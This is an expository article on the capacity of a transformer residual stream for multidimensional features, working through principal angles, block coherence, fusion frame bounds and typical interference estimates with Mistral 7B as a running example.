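# How many multidimensional features a residual stream can hold: limits from fusion frames and Grassmannian packings

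## Features that occupy subspaces, and the question of how many fit

A transformer language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute internally, try to break this list into features, or separate pieces of information such as the language of a text or the day of the week it mentions. Models seem to use more features than the list has entries, so the features must overlap, and this limits how many the list can hold in usable form. Most work on these limits assumes that a feature takes up a single direction. But some features take up a plane or a larger subspace, and the limits for them come from fusion frames (weighted collections of overlapping subspaces) and Grassmannian packings (arrangements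 that keep subspaces as far apart as possible).

### The residual stream and superposition

The residual stream is a list of numbers whose length, the width d, runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear map, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

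Because of this linearity, one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore not special, and a measure of how features share the space should depend only on the angles between them.

Space in the residual stream is probably scarce. An MLP layer, the part of each transformer block made up of ordinary neurons, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons upstream outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and the stream has to carry information from them to just as many neurons downstream.

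In the simplest picture, a feature is a direction in this space, and its value is how far the stream extends along that direction. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more than d features, so some of their directions must overlap. Researchers had speculated about superposition in several papers before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

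Their network takes a list of synthetic feature values, each zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise between 0 and 1. A matrix maps the list to fewer dimensions, and its transpose maps it back. The network then adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features in two dimensions, the result depends on the sparsity. At zero sparsity, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represents all five, arranged in a pentagon.

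The pentagon works because of the ReLU. Each feature is at 72 degrees to two of the others and at 144 degrees to the remaining two, so when one feature alone has the value 1, the readings for the other four are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A negative bias removes the positive ones but also shrinks the true value. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. Even with it, the scheme fails when several features are active together and their interference adds up, which is why sparsity matters.

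Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, and the web edition of the paper includes their comments. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far the results carry over to large networks.

### Why some features need more than a direction

A feature that occupies a single direction is described by one number, which is not enough for some things a model has to represent. The days of the week form a cycle, but placing them in order on a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Placing them evenly around a circle keeps each day next to its neighbours, and moving two days ahead becomes a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. A point on a circle has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so the feature needs a plane.

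Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such features in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many directions, each covering a short arc, because using only two would require both to be active on nearly every input, which training penalises. Directions for adjacent arcs are similar, so Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the resulting points. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small they found the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In layer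 8 of Mistral 7B they found the days and the months.

A model may not use a shape that appears in a plot of its activations. GPT-2 has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In the two models that did well, Engels and colleagues replaced the point on the circle for one day with the point for another and set everything else in the activation to its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did.

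The plane from the dictionary search worked nearly as well as a plane fitted directly to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, intervening on the dictionary plane pushed the old answer's score below the new one's by 2.01 on average, against 2.58 for the fitted plane. When the experimenters applied the layer-8 planes at layer 6, the dictionary plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. This is fairly good evidence that the dictionary plane is part of the model's own representation rather than an artefact of the prompts.

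Any two ordinary features also span a plane, of course, so a criterion has to separate a genuine two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features side by side. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a point in a k-dimensional space to every input on which it is active. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups for which one of these conditions holds:

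- The two groups are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are the example given. They often occur together, but they are two facts.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. An example is a code that gives each breed of dog an axis of its own.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one down to two values, so the two are far from independent, and because no line in the plane contains more than two of its points.

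Real data satisfy neither condition exactly, so in practice the test uses two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much one can be predicted from the other) at the rotation that makes it smallest, and it is zero for independent coordinates. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fall within any narrow band across the plane, and a high value suggests that part of the feature is really one-dimensional. For the days of the week in GPT-2, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025, the conference version) report a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Typical groups of dictionary elements have a lower separability index and a higher mixture index. In a ranking of 1,000 groups by a combination of the two scores, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When the scores were combined differently,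 the months fell to 105th, so the test finds good candidates but does not provide a sharp cutoff.

The value of k is also unclear for the circles. In most of the groups, the strongest axis of variation is an intensity that sets the circle's radius, and Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is closer to a cone, which takes three dimensions. *Talking Heads*, a study of how the layers of language models communicate, describes another case, a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 that indexes items by position.

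It is also unclear how common such features are. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 groups by hand and found no clearly irreducible features beyond the days and months. They suggest that most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, that the grouping method may be too weak, that some high-scoring groups may be features nobody has managed to interpret, or that there may be few to find.

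### The additive model and its interference

Engels and colleagues use these findings to formulate a multidimensional superposition hypothesis, under which the residual stream x is a sum of many more than d sparse, irreducible features. Each feature enters the sum through a matrix V_i with d rows and k columns. The subspaces these matrices span are nearly orthogonal, meaning that for some small δ, no unit vector in one subspace has a dot product larger than δ, in absolute value, with any unit vector in another. Ordinary superposition is the special case in which every V_i has a single column, so every feature lies along a line.

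The columns of V_i need not be perpendicular or have length 1, which makes them awkward to calculate with. Any such matrix with independent columns factors into U_i R_i, where U_i has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R_i is a k × k matrix. If f_i is the feature's original value, put z_i = R_i f_i. The model becomes

x = Σ_i U_i z_i

where U_i is an orthonormal basis of feature i's subspace and z_i holds the k coordinates of the feature's value in that basis. An inactive feature has z_i = 0. A different basis of the same subspace would rotate z_i and leave its length alone.

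Projection onto its subspace is the simplest way to read a feature back. Because the columns of U_i are orthonormal, U_i^T U_i is the identity matrix, and multiplying the stream by U_i^T gives

U_i^T x = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} U_i^T U_j z_j

The first term is the value we want, and the rest is interference, with one contribution from every other active feature. The k × k matrix U_i^T U_j contains the dot products between the basis vectors of the two subspaces. It is zero exactly when the subspaces are orthogonal. For k = 1 it is a single number, the cosine of the angle between the two directions (up to sign). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a residual term for whatever in the stream no feature accounts for. The formula above omits this term.

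Suppose two planes in four dimensions have orthonormal bases U_1 and U_2, and each basis vector of the second plane makes an angle θ with the corresponding basis vector of the first and is perpendicular to the other. Then U_1^T U_2 is cos θ times the identity. If the first plane holds the months and the second holds the days of the week, and only a day is active, the months readout should be zero but is instead a copy of the day's point scaled by cos θ. This interference is small when cos θ = 0.1. But if 50 features of length 1 are active in a larger space, and each of the other 49 adds an error of length 0.1 to the readout of one feature, the total error could reach 4.9 if the errors all point the same way. If their directions are random, the total will typically be about 0.7, still most of the signal's length of 1.

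A network can do better than projection alone, because its later layers apply nonlinear functions to what they read. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension in opposite directions and each is on with probability p. The stored number is the first feature's value minus the second's. A ReLU on this number and another on its negative recover both features, except when both are on, which happens with probability p². As p shrinks, the share of each feature's variance that the ReLUs recover approaches 100%, while the best linear readout recovers 50% however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as having two parts, overlapping directions and a decoder that recovers every feature to a stated tolerance. So "how many features fit" can mean how many subspaces one can arrange with little overlap, or how many one can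 store and still read, and the answers differ. They count seven quantities that the literature calls capacity.

### A running case

If N subspaces of dimension k are mutually orthogonal, their orthonormal bases together form a set of Nk perpendicular unit vectors. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d such vectors, so N is at most d/k. This is the baseline with zero interference.

The example here is Mistral 7B, whose residual stream has width d = 4096. The autoencoders that Engels and colleagues trained on it have 16 times as many dictionary elements, or N = 65,536. The feature dimension k is 1 for a single direction, 2 for a circle, or 4, which is slightly more than the cone requires. The number of features active on one input, s = 50, is an assumed round figure.

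| k | Most features without overlap (d/k) | Total dimensions of 65,536 features (Nk) | Nk divided by d | Dimensions active on one input (sk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 32 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 262,144 | 64 | 200 |

The values in the last column are small compared with the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Even at k = 4, fifty active features occupy under 5% of them. The stream therefore has enough room for the active features. The difficulty is that any 50 of the 65,536 features could be active, and the readout has to work for every combination.

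N may not be an accurate count of the features. The experimenters chose the size of the dictionary, and about 1,000 of its elements ended up dead, meaning they almost never activate. Several elements may also represent one circle, in which case 65,536 overstates the number of separate features. For k = 2 and k = 4 the figure is hypothetical, since the search in Mistral found only two circles. Holding N fixed while k changes still isolates the effect of the extra dimensions.

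### The order of the estimate

Estimating how many such features the stream can hold requires answering several questions, most of which depend on the answers to earlier ones.

1. How much do two subspaces overlap? Two lines form one angle, but two k-dimensional subspaces form k of them, and there is more than one sensible way to reduce these to a single number.
2. How little interference can N subspaces produce on average, once Nk exceeds d?
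3. How far apart can the closest two be, and do arrangements exist that reach the limit?
4. If the worst overlap may not exceed some δ, how many subspaces fit? Engels and colleagues prove that the number can grow exponentially with d, though their upper and lower bounds lie far apart.
5. How many of the stored features can be active together before the readout fails?
6. What are k, N and s in a real model? Sparse autoencoders answer in single directions, whereas block-sparse featurizers learn whole subspaces.
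7. Do trained networks spread their features as evenly as the optimal arrangements do?
8. How much of what the bounds rule out, or allow, applies to the capacity of an actual model?

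## Measuring the overlap between two subspaces

When feature j is active, the readout of feature i includes the error U_i^T U_j z_j. Their interference therefore depends on the k × k matrix M = U_i^T U_j. For two planes, M has four entries, which change if we choose different bases for the same planes. A useful measure of overlap must be the same for every choice of basis.

### Principal angles

The first principal angle between two k-dimensional subspaces is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair that gave the first, and so on, up to k angles, each between 0 and 90 degrees. The subspaces are orthogonal if all the angles are 90 degrees and coincide if all are zero.

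The cosines of the angles are the singular values of M, so the angles can be computed without a search. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection. The singular values are the stretch factors. Any unit vector in subspace i has the form U_i a, where a is a unit vector with k entries, and any unit vector in subspace j has the form U_j b. Their dot product is a^T M b. Its maximum is the largest singular value, σ_1, so σ_1 is the cosine of the smallest angle. Repeating the maximization with each new pair of vectors perpendicular to the earlier ones gives the remaining singular values in order. Dhillon, Heath and colleagues (2007) credit this method to Björck and Golub in *Constructing Packings in Grassmannian Manifolds via Alternating Projection*. Choosing a new orthonormal basis for either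 subspace only multiplies M by a rotation or reflection, which does not change the singular values.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in three dimensions. One plane contains the first two coordinate axes, and the other contains the first axis and the vector (0, 1/2, √3/2). M is then diagonal with entries 1 and 1/2, so the angles are 0 and 60 degrees. One angle must be 0 because any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share a line. Likewise, any two k-dimensional subspaces share a direction when d is less than 2k. In the running case, d is 4,096 and k is at most 4, so two features need not share a direction.

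### Worst overlap, total overlap and chordal distance

The worst overlap, δ, is the cosine of the smallest principal angle, or σ_1. It limits the error that one feature can cause in the readout of another:

‖U_i^T U_j z_j‖ ≤ δ ‖z_j‖

The two sides are equal when z_j points in the direction that makes the smallest angle with subspace i.

The total overlap is the sum of the squared cosines of all k angles. Let P_i = U_i U_i^T, the matrix that projects any vector onto subspace i. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it does not change when the first factor of a product moves to the end. Hence

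tr(P_i P_j) = tr(U_i U_i^T U_j U_j^T) = tr(M^T M) = cos²θ_1 + … + cos²θ_k

The trace of M^T M is also the sum of M's squared entries, so computing the total overlap does not require a singular value decomposition. The overlap ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to k for identical ones.

Total overlap determines the typical error. If z_j has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction within its subspace, the average of z_j z_j^T is the identity matrix divided by k, so the average squared length of the error is tr(P_i P_j)/k.

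The chordal distance turns the same information into a distance:

d_c = √(k − tr(P_i P_j)) = √(sin²θ_1 + … + sin²θ_k)

Sloane (1998), in *Packing Planes in Four Dimensions and Other Mysteries*, explains the name "chordal distance" by treating each projection matrix as a point in the space of all d × d matrices. The squared straight-line distance between two such points is tr(P_i) + tr(P_j) − 2 tr(P_i P_j) = 2k − 2 tr(P_i P_j) = 2d_c². All the points lie on a sphere, so the straight line between two of them is a chord, and d_c is its length divided by √2. Increasing the chordal distance between two subspaces is equivalent to reducing their total overlap.

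The worst overlap and the total overlap constrain each other. Since δ² is one of the k terms in the total overlap, and none of the terms is larger,

δ² ≤ tr(P_i P_j) ≤ k δ²

For a given total overlap T, the worst overlap therefore ranges from √(T/k), when all the angles are equal, to √T, when all but one are 90 degrees. Subspaces are equi-isoclinic when all their principal angles are equal and the same across all pairs, so their worst overlap is the smallest possible for their total overlap.

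### Two pairs of planes with the same total overlap

Suppose the first plane in a four-dimensional space contains the first two coordinate axes, and we compare two candidates for the second plane. Candidate A has the basis vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Candidate B has the basis vectors (0.424, 0, 0.906, 0) and (0, 0.424, 0, 0.906).

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines of the principal angles | 0.6 and 0 | 0.424 and 0.424 |
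| Total overlap | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Chordal distance | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Worst overlap | 0.6 | 0.424 |

If the days of the week are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 in the second plane, with Monday on the first basis vector, and nothing is active in the first plane, any nonzero reading from the first plane is an error. With candidate B, this error has length 0.424 for every day. With candidate A, it is 0.6 for Monday, 0.37 for Tuesday and Sunday, 0.13 for Wednesday and Saturday, and 0.54 for Thursday and Friday. The root-mean-square error over the week is 0.424 for both candidates because their total overlaps are equal. But if the readout works only for errors up to 0.5, it fails on Monday, Thursday and Friday with candidate A and never fails with candidate B.

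Total overlap is the right measure for typical interference. When many features of length 1 are active and their values point in independent random directions, their squared errors add on average, so the expected squared error in one readout is the sum of the total overlaps divided by k. Two random k-dimensional subspaces have an average total overlap of k²/d. In the running case, 49 other active features in random subspaces cause a root-mean-square error of √(49k/d) in each readout, which is 0.11 for k = 1, 0.15 for k = 2 and 0.22 for k = 4.

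A guarantee has to hold even when the errors line up, so it depends on the worst overlap, δ. The error is then at most 49δ, so keeping it below 0.5 on every input would require δ to be about 0.01 or less. One pair with a large overlap can make this bound looser than necessary. Elhamifar and Vidal (2011), in *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization*, instead sum each subspace's overlaps with the others that could be active, and take the largest sum. Their example has four lines in a plane. Two are separated by a small angle θ, and each of the other two is perpendicular to one of them. If θ is 10 degrees, three times the worst overlap is 3 cos θ, or 2.95, but each line's overlaps with the other three add up to at most cos θ + sin θ, or 1.16.

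The best arrangement also depends on the choice of measure. Sloane and his collaborators searched numerically for the best three planes in four dimensions. Under chordal distance, the planes they found have principal angles of 60 and 60 degrees. Under geodesic distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared angles, the best planes have angles of 30 and 90 degrees. The second arrangement is worse for interference, with a total overlap of 0.75 instead of 0.5 and a worst overlap of 0.87 instead of 0.5. The worst overlap can also be large in the best arrangement under chordal distance. For six planes, that arrangement has angles of 90 and about 27 degrees between every pair, so the worst overlap is 0.89, although the same total overlap spread evenly over two angles would give 0.63.

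### Overlap scores in published work

Studies of language models usually report one number per pair of subspaces, but they don't all compute it the same way. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) averages the squared cosines, which for subspaces of equal dimension is the total overlap divided by k. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts such as months, averages the cosines without squaring them. This unsquared average is 0.3 for candidate A and 0.424 for candidate B, so A appears to overlap less even though its worst overlap is larger.

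Any of these scores should be compared with its value for random subspaces. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces, fitted separately in domains such as medicine and code, within a space of 5,120 dimensions. The average squared cosine between the persona subspaces of different domains is 0.513, about 657 times the random value of 4/5120. The multiple is this large mostly because the random value is so small in a high-dimensional space, and the style subspaces have an even higher average, 0.801. The inequality above implies that at least one pair of persona subspaces has a worst overlap of 0.72 or more.

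Large subspaces overlap heavily even when they are random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the spans of clusters of dictionary vectors from autoencoders trained with different random seeds. In GPT-2, where the main cluster spans 455 dimensions, the average squared cosine is 0.683, but random subspaces of those sizes would score 0.592. In Pythia-6.9B, where the cluster spans 114 dimensions, the score is only 0.274, but this is stronger evidence of agreement because the random value is 0.029.

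The baseline can also help identify which score a study uses. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, track pairs of learned three-dimensional blocks in a 128-dimensional toy space. Some pairs settle on the same feature. Their overlap rises to about 0.3 early in training, then falls until the blocks are nearly orthogonal. The caption gives the overlap as the sum of squared cosines, and the text describes 0.3 as twice the random level. But for random blocks that sum averages 9/128, or about 0.07. The root-mean-square cosine for random blocks is √(3/128), or about 0.15, which is half of 0.3, so the plot probably shows that instead.

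### δ-orthogonality and block coherence

Engels and colleagues call the near-orthogonality in their superposition hypothesis δ-orthogonality. This condition caps σ_1, the largest dot product between unit vectors from two subspaces, and puts no further limit on the remaining angles.

Signal processing has its own names for this quantity, from work on recovering block-sparse signals, in which only a few blocks of coefficients are nonzero. Elhamifar and Vidal call it mutual subspace coherence. Calderbank, Thompson and Xie (2013), in *On Block Coherence of Frames*, call it worst-case block coherence. But Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, who introduced block coherence in this form, divide by the block size. When the vectors within each block are orthonormal,

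block coherence = δ/k

where δ is the largest worst overlap over all pairs of blocks.

Block coherence divides the worst overlap, δ, by k to make it comparable with ordinary coherence, the largest dot product between any two single columns. If no entry of M is larger than μ in absolute value, σ_1 can be as large as kμ but no larger, so δ/k never exceeds μ. However, dividing by k makes the scale depend on k. Two four-dimensional blocks that share a direction have a worst overlap of 1, the highest possible, but a block coherence of only 0.25.

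| Name | Used by | In terms of δ | Value for k = 4 and δ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-orthogonality | Engels and colleagues | δ | 0.08 |
| Mutual subspace coherence | Elhamifar and Vidal | δ | 0.08 |
| Worst-case block coherence | Calderbank and colleagues | δ | 0.08 |
| Block coherence | Eldar and colleagues | δ/k | 0.02 |

Putting a block coherence of 0.02 from one paper into a formula that expects δ understates the interference by a factor of four. This mistake is easy to make because Elhamifar and Vidal write that block coherence and mutual subspace coherence coincide for orthonormal blocks, although the formula they quote for block coherence divides by k. The recovery conditions they quote for the two measures match only if block coherence is multiplied by k.

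### From single vectors to the subspaces they span

Sparse autoencoders produce single dictionary vectors, which are usually compared by cosine similarity. Two groups of vectors can have small cosines between them and still span subspaces with a large worst overlap, even if each group is orthonormal, because the small cosines can add up. For example, if k = 4 and every cosine between two orthonormal groups is 0.1, M is a 4 × 4 matrix filled with 0.1, and its largest singular value is 0.4. This is the dot product between the normalized sum of one group's vectors and the normalized sum of the other's.

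Engels and colleagues prove a limit for groups that are only nearly orthonormal. They assume two groups of k unit vectors each, where any two of the 2k vectors have a cosine of at most c in absolute value. The proof has three steps.

1. Write a unit vector y in the span of the first group as a combination of its vectors, with coefficients a_1 to a_k. The matrix of dot products within the group has ones on its diagonal and entries of at most c elsewhere. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, which confines eigenvalues to intervals around the diagonal entries, its eigenvalues are all at least 1 − c(k − 1). The sum of the squared coefficients is therefore at most 1/(1 − c(k − 1)).
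2. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the absolute values |a_1| + … + |a_k| is largest when all k are equal. It is therefore at most √(k/(1 − c(k − 1))), which is below √(k/(1 − ck)).
3. The dot product of y with a unit vector in the other span is a sum of k² terms. Each is a product of one coefficient from either side and a cosine of at most c, so the total is at most c times the product of the two sums of absolute values.

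The worst overlap is therefore at most ck/(1 − ck) if ck is below 1. Engels and colleagues also use δ for the cosine between the vectors, so the factor in their proof is δk/(1 − δk).

With c = 0.1, the limit is 0.25 for planes and 0.67 for four-dimensional subspaces. The true worst case for planes is close to the limit. If the two vectors of each plane have a cosine of −0.1 and every cosine between the planes is 0.1, the sums of the two planes' vectors have a cosine of 0.4/1.8, or 0.22. For the limit to guarantee an overlap of at most 0.1, the cosines must be at most 0.045 for planes and 0.023 for k = 4. Once c reaches 1/(2k), the limit is 1, which every pair of subspaces satisfies.

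The lemma also requires the vectors within a group to be nearly orthogonal, whereas Engels and colleagues cluster dictionary vectors whose cosines are high. They argue that the spans of different clusters are approximately T-orthogonal by construction, where T is the cosine below which they cut the links between vectors. This does not follow, as an example in three dimensions shows. Let the first cluster contain (0.975, 0, 0.224) and (0.975, 0, −0.224), and let the second contain (0, 0.975, 0.224) and (0, 0.975, −0.224). The cosine is 0.9 within each cluster and about 0.05 in absolute value between clusters. Yet both spans contain the third coordinate axis, so their worst overlap is 1.

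Whether such an overlap does harm depends on how far the features move along the shared direction. In this example, the vectors of each cluster mostly agree, and only their small difference lies along the shared axis, so a feature whose values stay near the main axis would leak little. There is more reason for concern with the circles that Engels and colleagues found, because the strongest axis of those clusters is intensity, and the day or month is in the weaker axes perpendicular to it, where cosine similarity between dictionary vectors is least informative. It is safer to find the axes that carry each feature's values, take an orthonormal basis U_i for them, and compute the singular values of U_i^T U_j.

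## The least average interference: fusion frames

When Nk exceeds d, the N subspaces cannot all be orthogonal to one another, so some of them must interfere. Fusion frame theory gives the smallest possible average overlap between pairs, which can be used to estimate the error in a typical readout.

### Subspaces, weights and the operator S

A fusion frame is a collection of N subspaces, each with a positive weight w_i, for which there are two constants A and B, with 0 < A ≤ B, such that every vector x satisfies

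A‖x‖² ≤ Σ_i w_i² ‖P_i x‖² ≤ B‖x‖²

Here P_i is the projection onto subspace i, as before. The middle term is the weighted sum of the energy (squared length) that the N readouts pick up from x. The lower bound A ensures that no direction is orthogonal to every subspace, and the upper bound B limits how much energy the readouts can pick up from any one direction.

The fusion frame operator is the d × d matrix

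S = Σ_i w_i² P_i

The middle term equals x^T S x, so the best possible A and B are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. In a finite-dimensional space, any subspaces that together span the space form a fusion frame. This is a weak condition, so the useful information is how close A and B are.

Take three lines in the plane, at 60 degrees to each other, with unit weights. Their projection matrices are

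P_1 = [1, 0; 0, 0]
P_2 = [1/4, √3/4; √3/4, 3/4]
P_3 = [1/4, −√3/4; −√3/4, 3/4]

where a semicolon separates the rows. They add up to 1.5 times the identity, so A and B are both 1.5, and the three readouts together pick up the same energy from every unit vector. Without the third line, the eigenvalues of S are 0.5 and 1.5. The remaining two readouts then pick up three times as much energy from the direction halfway between their lines as from the direction perpendicular to it.

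*Frames of subspaces*, by Casazza and Kutyniok, introduced the idea as a way to build large frames out of local pieces. A frame is the special case k = 1, a set of vectors that spans the space and may contain more than d members. A follow-up paper changed the name to "fusion frames" because readers might confuse "frames of subspaces" with "frames in subspaces", according to *A Survey of Fusion Frames in Hilbert Spaces* (Köhldorfer, Balazs and colleagues, 2023). The applications came from signal processing. *Robust Dimension Reduction, Fusion Frames, and Grassmannian Packings* (Kutyniok, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2007) describes clusters of cheap sensors that each report a partial measurement, computations divided among several processors, and data packets that a network may lose.

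In these applications the subspaces measure an existing signal, whereas in a residual stream the features add up to produce the vector. The operator S is useful in both cases. Suppose the features are independent, and each feature's value has mean zero and no preferred direction within its subspace. Let E_i be the average energy of feature i over all inputs, including those on which it is inactive. Then the average of x x^T is Σ_i (E_i/k) P_i, which is the fusion frame operator with weights w_i² = E_i/k. A feature's squared weight can therefore represent its average energy per dimension, and S describes how much the stream varies in each direction.

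### Tightness and redundancy

A fusion frame is tight if A = B, which means that S is A times the identity. Taking the trace of both sides gives A d = Σ_i w_i² k. With unit weights,

A = Nk/d

This ratio is the redundancy, the number of times the subspaces cover the space. In the running case it is 16 for k = 1, 32 for k = 2 and 64 for k = 4.

Tightness makes it easy to recover a vector from its projections, since x = (1/A) Σ_i w_i² P_i x. This formula is exact however many features are active, but it adds up all N readouts, including their interference, and returns the whole stream without identifying which features produced it.

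Tightness also fixes the total amount of interference. If a single feature is active in a tight fusion frame with unit weights and its value has length 1, the squared lengths of the N readouts add up to Nk/d. The feature's own readout contributes 1, so the others contribute Nk/d − 1. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the squares of the four unwanted readings add up to 5/2 − 1 = 1.5. In the running case with k = 2, the unwanted total is 31, spread over 65,535 readouts.

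### The lower bound on the average overlap

The bound follows from comparing the trace of S with the trace of S². Heineken, Llarena and Morillas (2016), in *On the Minimizers of the Fusion Frame Potential*, call tr(S²) the fusion frame potential. They credit Benedetto and Fickus with the version for single vectors and Casazza and Fickus with the extension to subspaces. With unit weights, the argument has five steps.

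1. Each projection has trace k, so tr(S) = Nk. This is the sum of the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d of S, and their mean is therefore Nk/d.
2. The potential is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Splitting each eigenvalue into the mean and a deviation from it gives tr(S²) = (Nk)²/d + Σ_m (λ_m − Nk/d)².
3. The last sum cannot be negative, so tr(S²) ≥ (Nk)²/d. Equality requires every eigenvalue to equal Nk/d, which is to say that the fusion frame is tight.
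4. Multiplying out the square of S = Σ_i P_i gives tr(S²) = Σ_i tr(P_i) + Σ_{i≠j} tr(P_i P_j). The first sum is Nk, and the second is the total overlap added up over all ordered pairs.
5. The overlaps therefore add up to at least (Nk)²/d − Nk. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the average total overlap is at least

k(Nk − d) / (d(N − 1))

This value is zero when Nk = d, where orthogonal subspaces fill the space exactly. As N grows, it approaches k²/d, the average for random subspaces. For the three lines in the plane, it is 1/4, the squared cosine of 60 degrees.

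Kutyniok and colleagues describe nine planes in six dimensions where both principal angles between every pair are 60 degrees. The total overlap of each pair is 2 cos² 60° = 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, which matches the formula's value of 2(18 − 6)/(6 × 8) = 0.5.

The second step also shows that the potential is the squared distance between S and a multiple of the identity, plus a constant, so lowering it is the same as making the coverage of the space more even. Massey, Ruiz and Stojanoff (2008), in *The structure of minimizers of the frame potential on fusion frames*, state this identity for operators scaled to have trace 1. They also prove that, in complex spaces with fixed weights and dimensions, all local minima of the potential have the same eigenvalues and hence the same value, so a procedure that improves an arrangement by small steps cannot end in a local minimum worse than the best one.

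In a tight fusion frame, the bound holds feature by feature as well as on average. Multiplying S = A I by P_j and taking the trace gives

Σ_{i≠j} tr(P_i P_j) = (A − 1) k

for every j. Each subspace has the same sum of overlaps with the rest, although it may divide that sum among them very unevenly.

### From overlap to typical interference

As before, if the active features have length 1 and their values point in independent random directions, feature j adds an expected energy of tr(P_i P_j)/k to the error in the readout of feature i. If the other s − 1 active features are a random selection from the N − 1 available, and the fusion frame is tight, the expected energy of the whole error is

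(s − 1)(Nk − d) / (d(N − 1)) ≈ (s − 1)k/d

The approximation holds because an even arrangement spreads the energy of a randomly selected feature equally over all d dimensions. A readout that covers k dimensions therefore picks up, on average, k/d of the energy of each other active feature. *Tight p-fusion frames* (Bachoc and Ehler, 2012) uses the same fraction for the average energy that a unit vector has in a k-dimensional subspace.

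For the running case, with s = 50, the square roots of these energies are as follows.

| k | Least average total overlap | Average for random subspaces (k²/d) | Typical error, tight arrangement | Typical error, random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000229 | 0.000244 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 0.000946 | 0.000977 | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| 4 | 0.003845 | 0.003906 | 21.7% | 21.9% |

The errors are percentages of the length of one feature's value. For comparison, on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and neighbouring days of the week 0.87.

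Random subspaces give the values found earlier, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.22. The fusion frame bound shows that no arrangement can do much better on average. The best arrangement lowers the average overlap by a fraction of roughly d/(Nk), which is 1/16, 1/32 or 1/64 here, and the error by about half that fraction. A network that placed its features at random would therefore do almost as well on this measure as the best arrangement.

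The number of stored features also has little effect once it is well above d/k. For planes, with 50 of them active, a tight arrangement gives these errors:

| Planes stored (N) | Redundancy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 0% |
| 4,096 | 2 | 10.9% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 13.4% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 14.5% |
| 65,536 | 32 | 15.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 512 | 15.5% |

Storing sixteen times as many planes as in the running case raises the error by only 0.3 percentage points. The number of active dimensions matters far more. Fifty active planes, 100 active lines and 25 active four-dimensional subspaces all have 100 active dimensions, and all give an error of 15% to 16%. Doubling s or k multiplies the error by about 1.4. Average interference therefore limits how many features can be active together, but hardly limits how many a stream can store.

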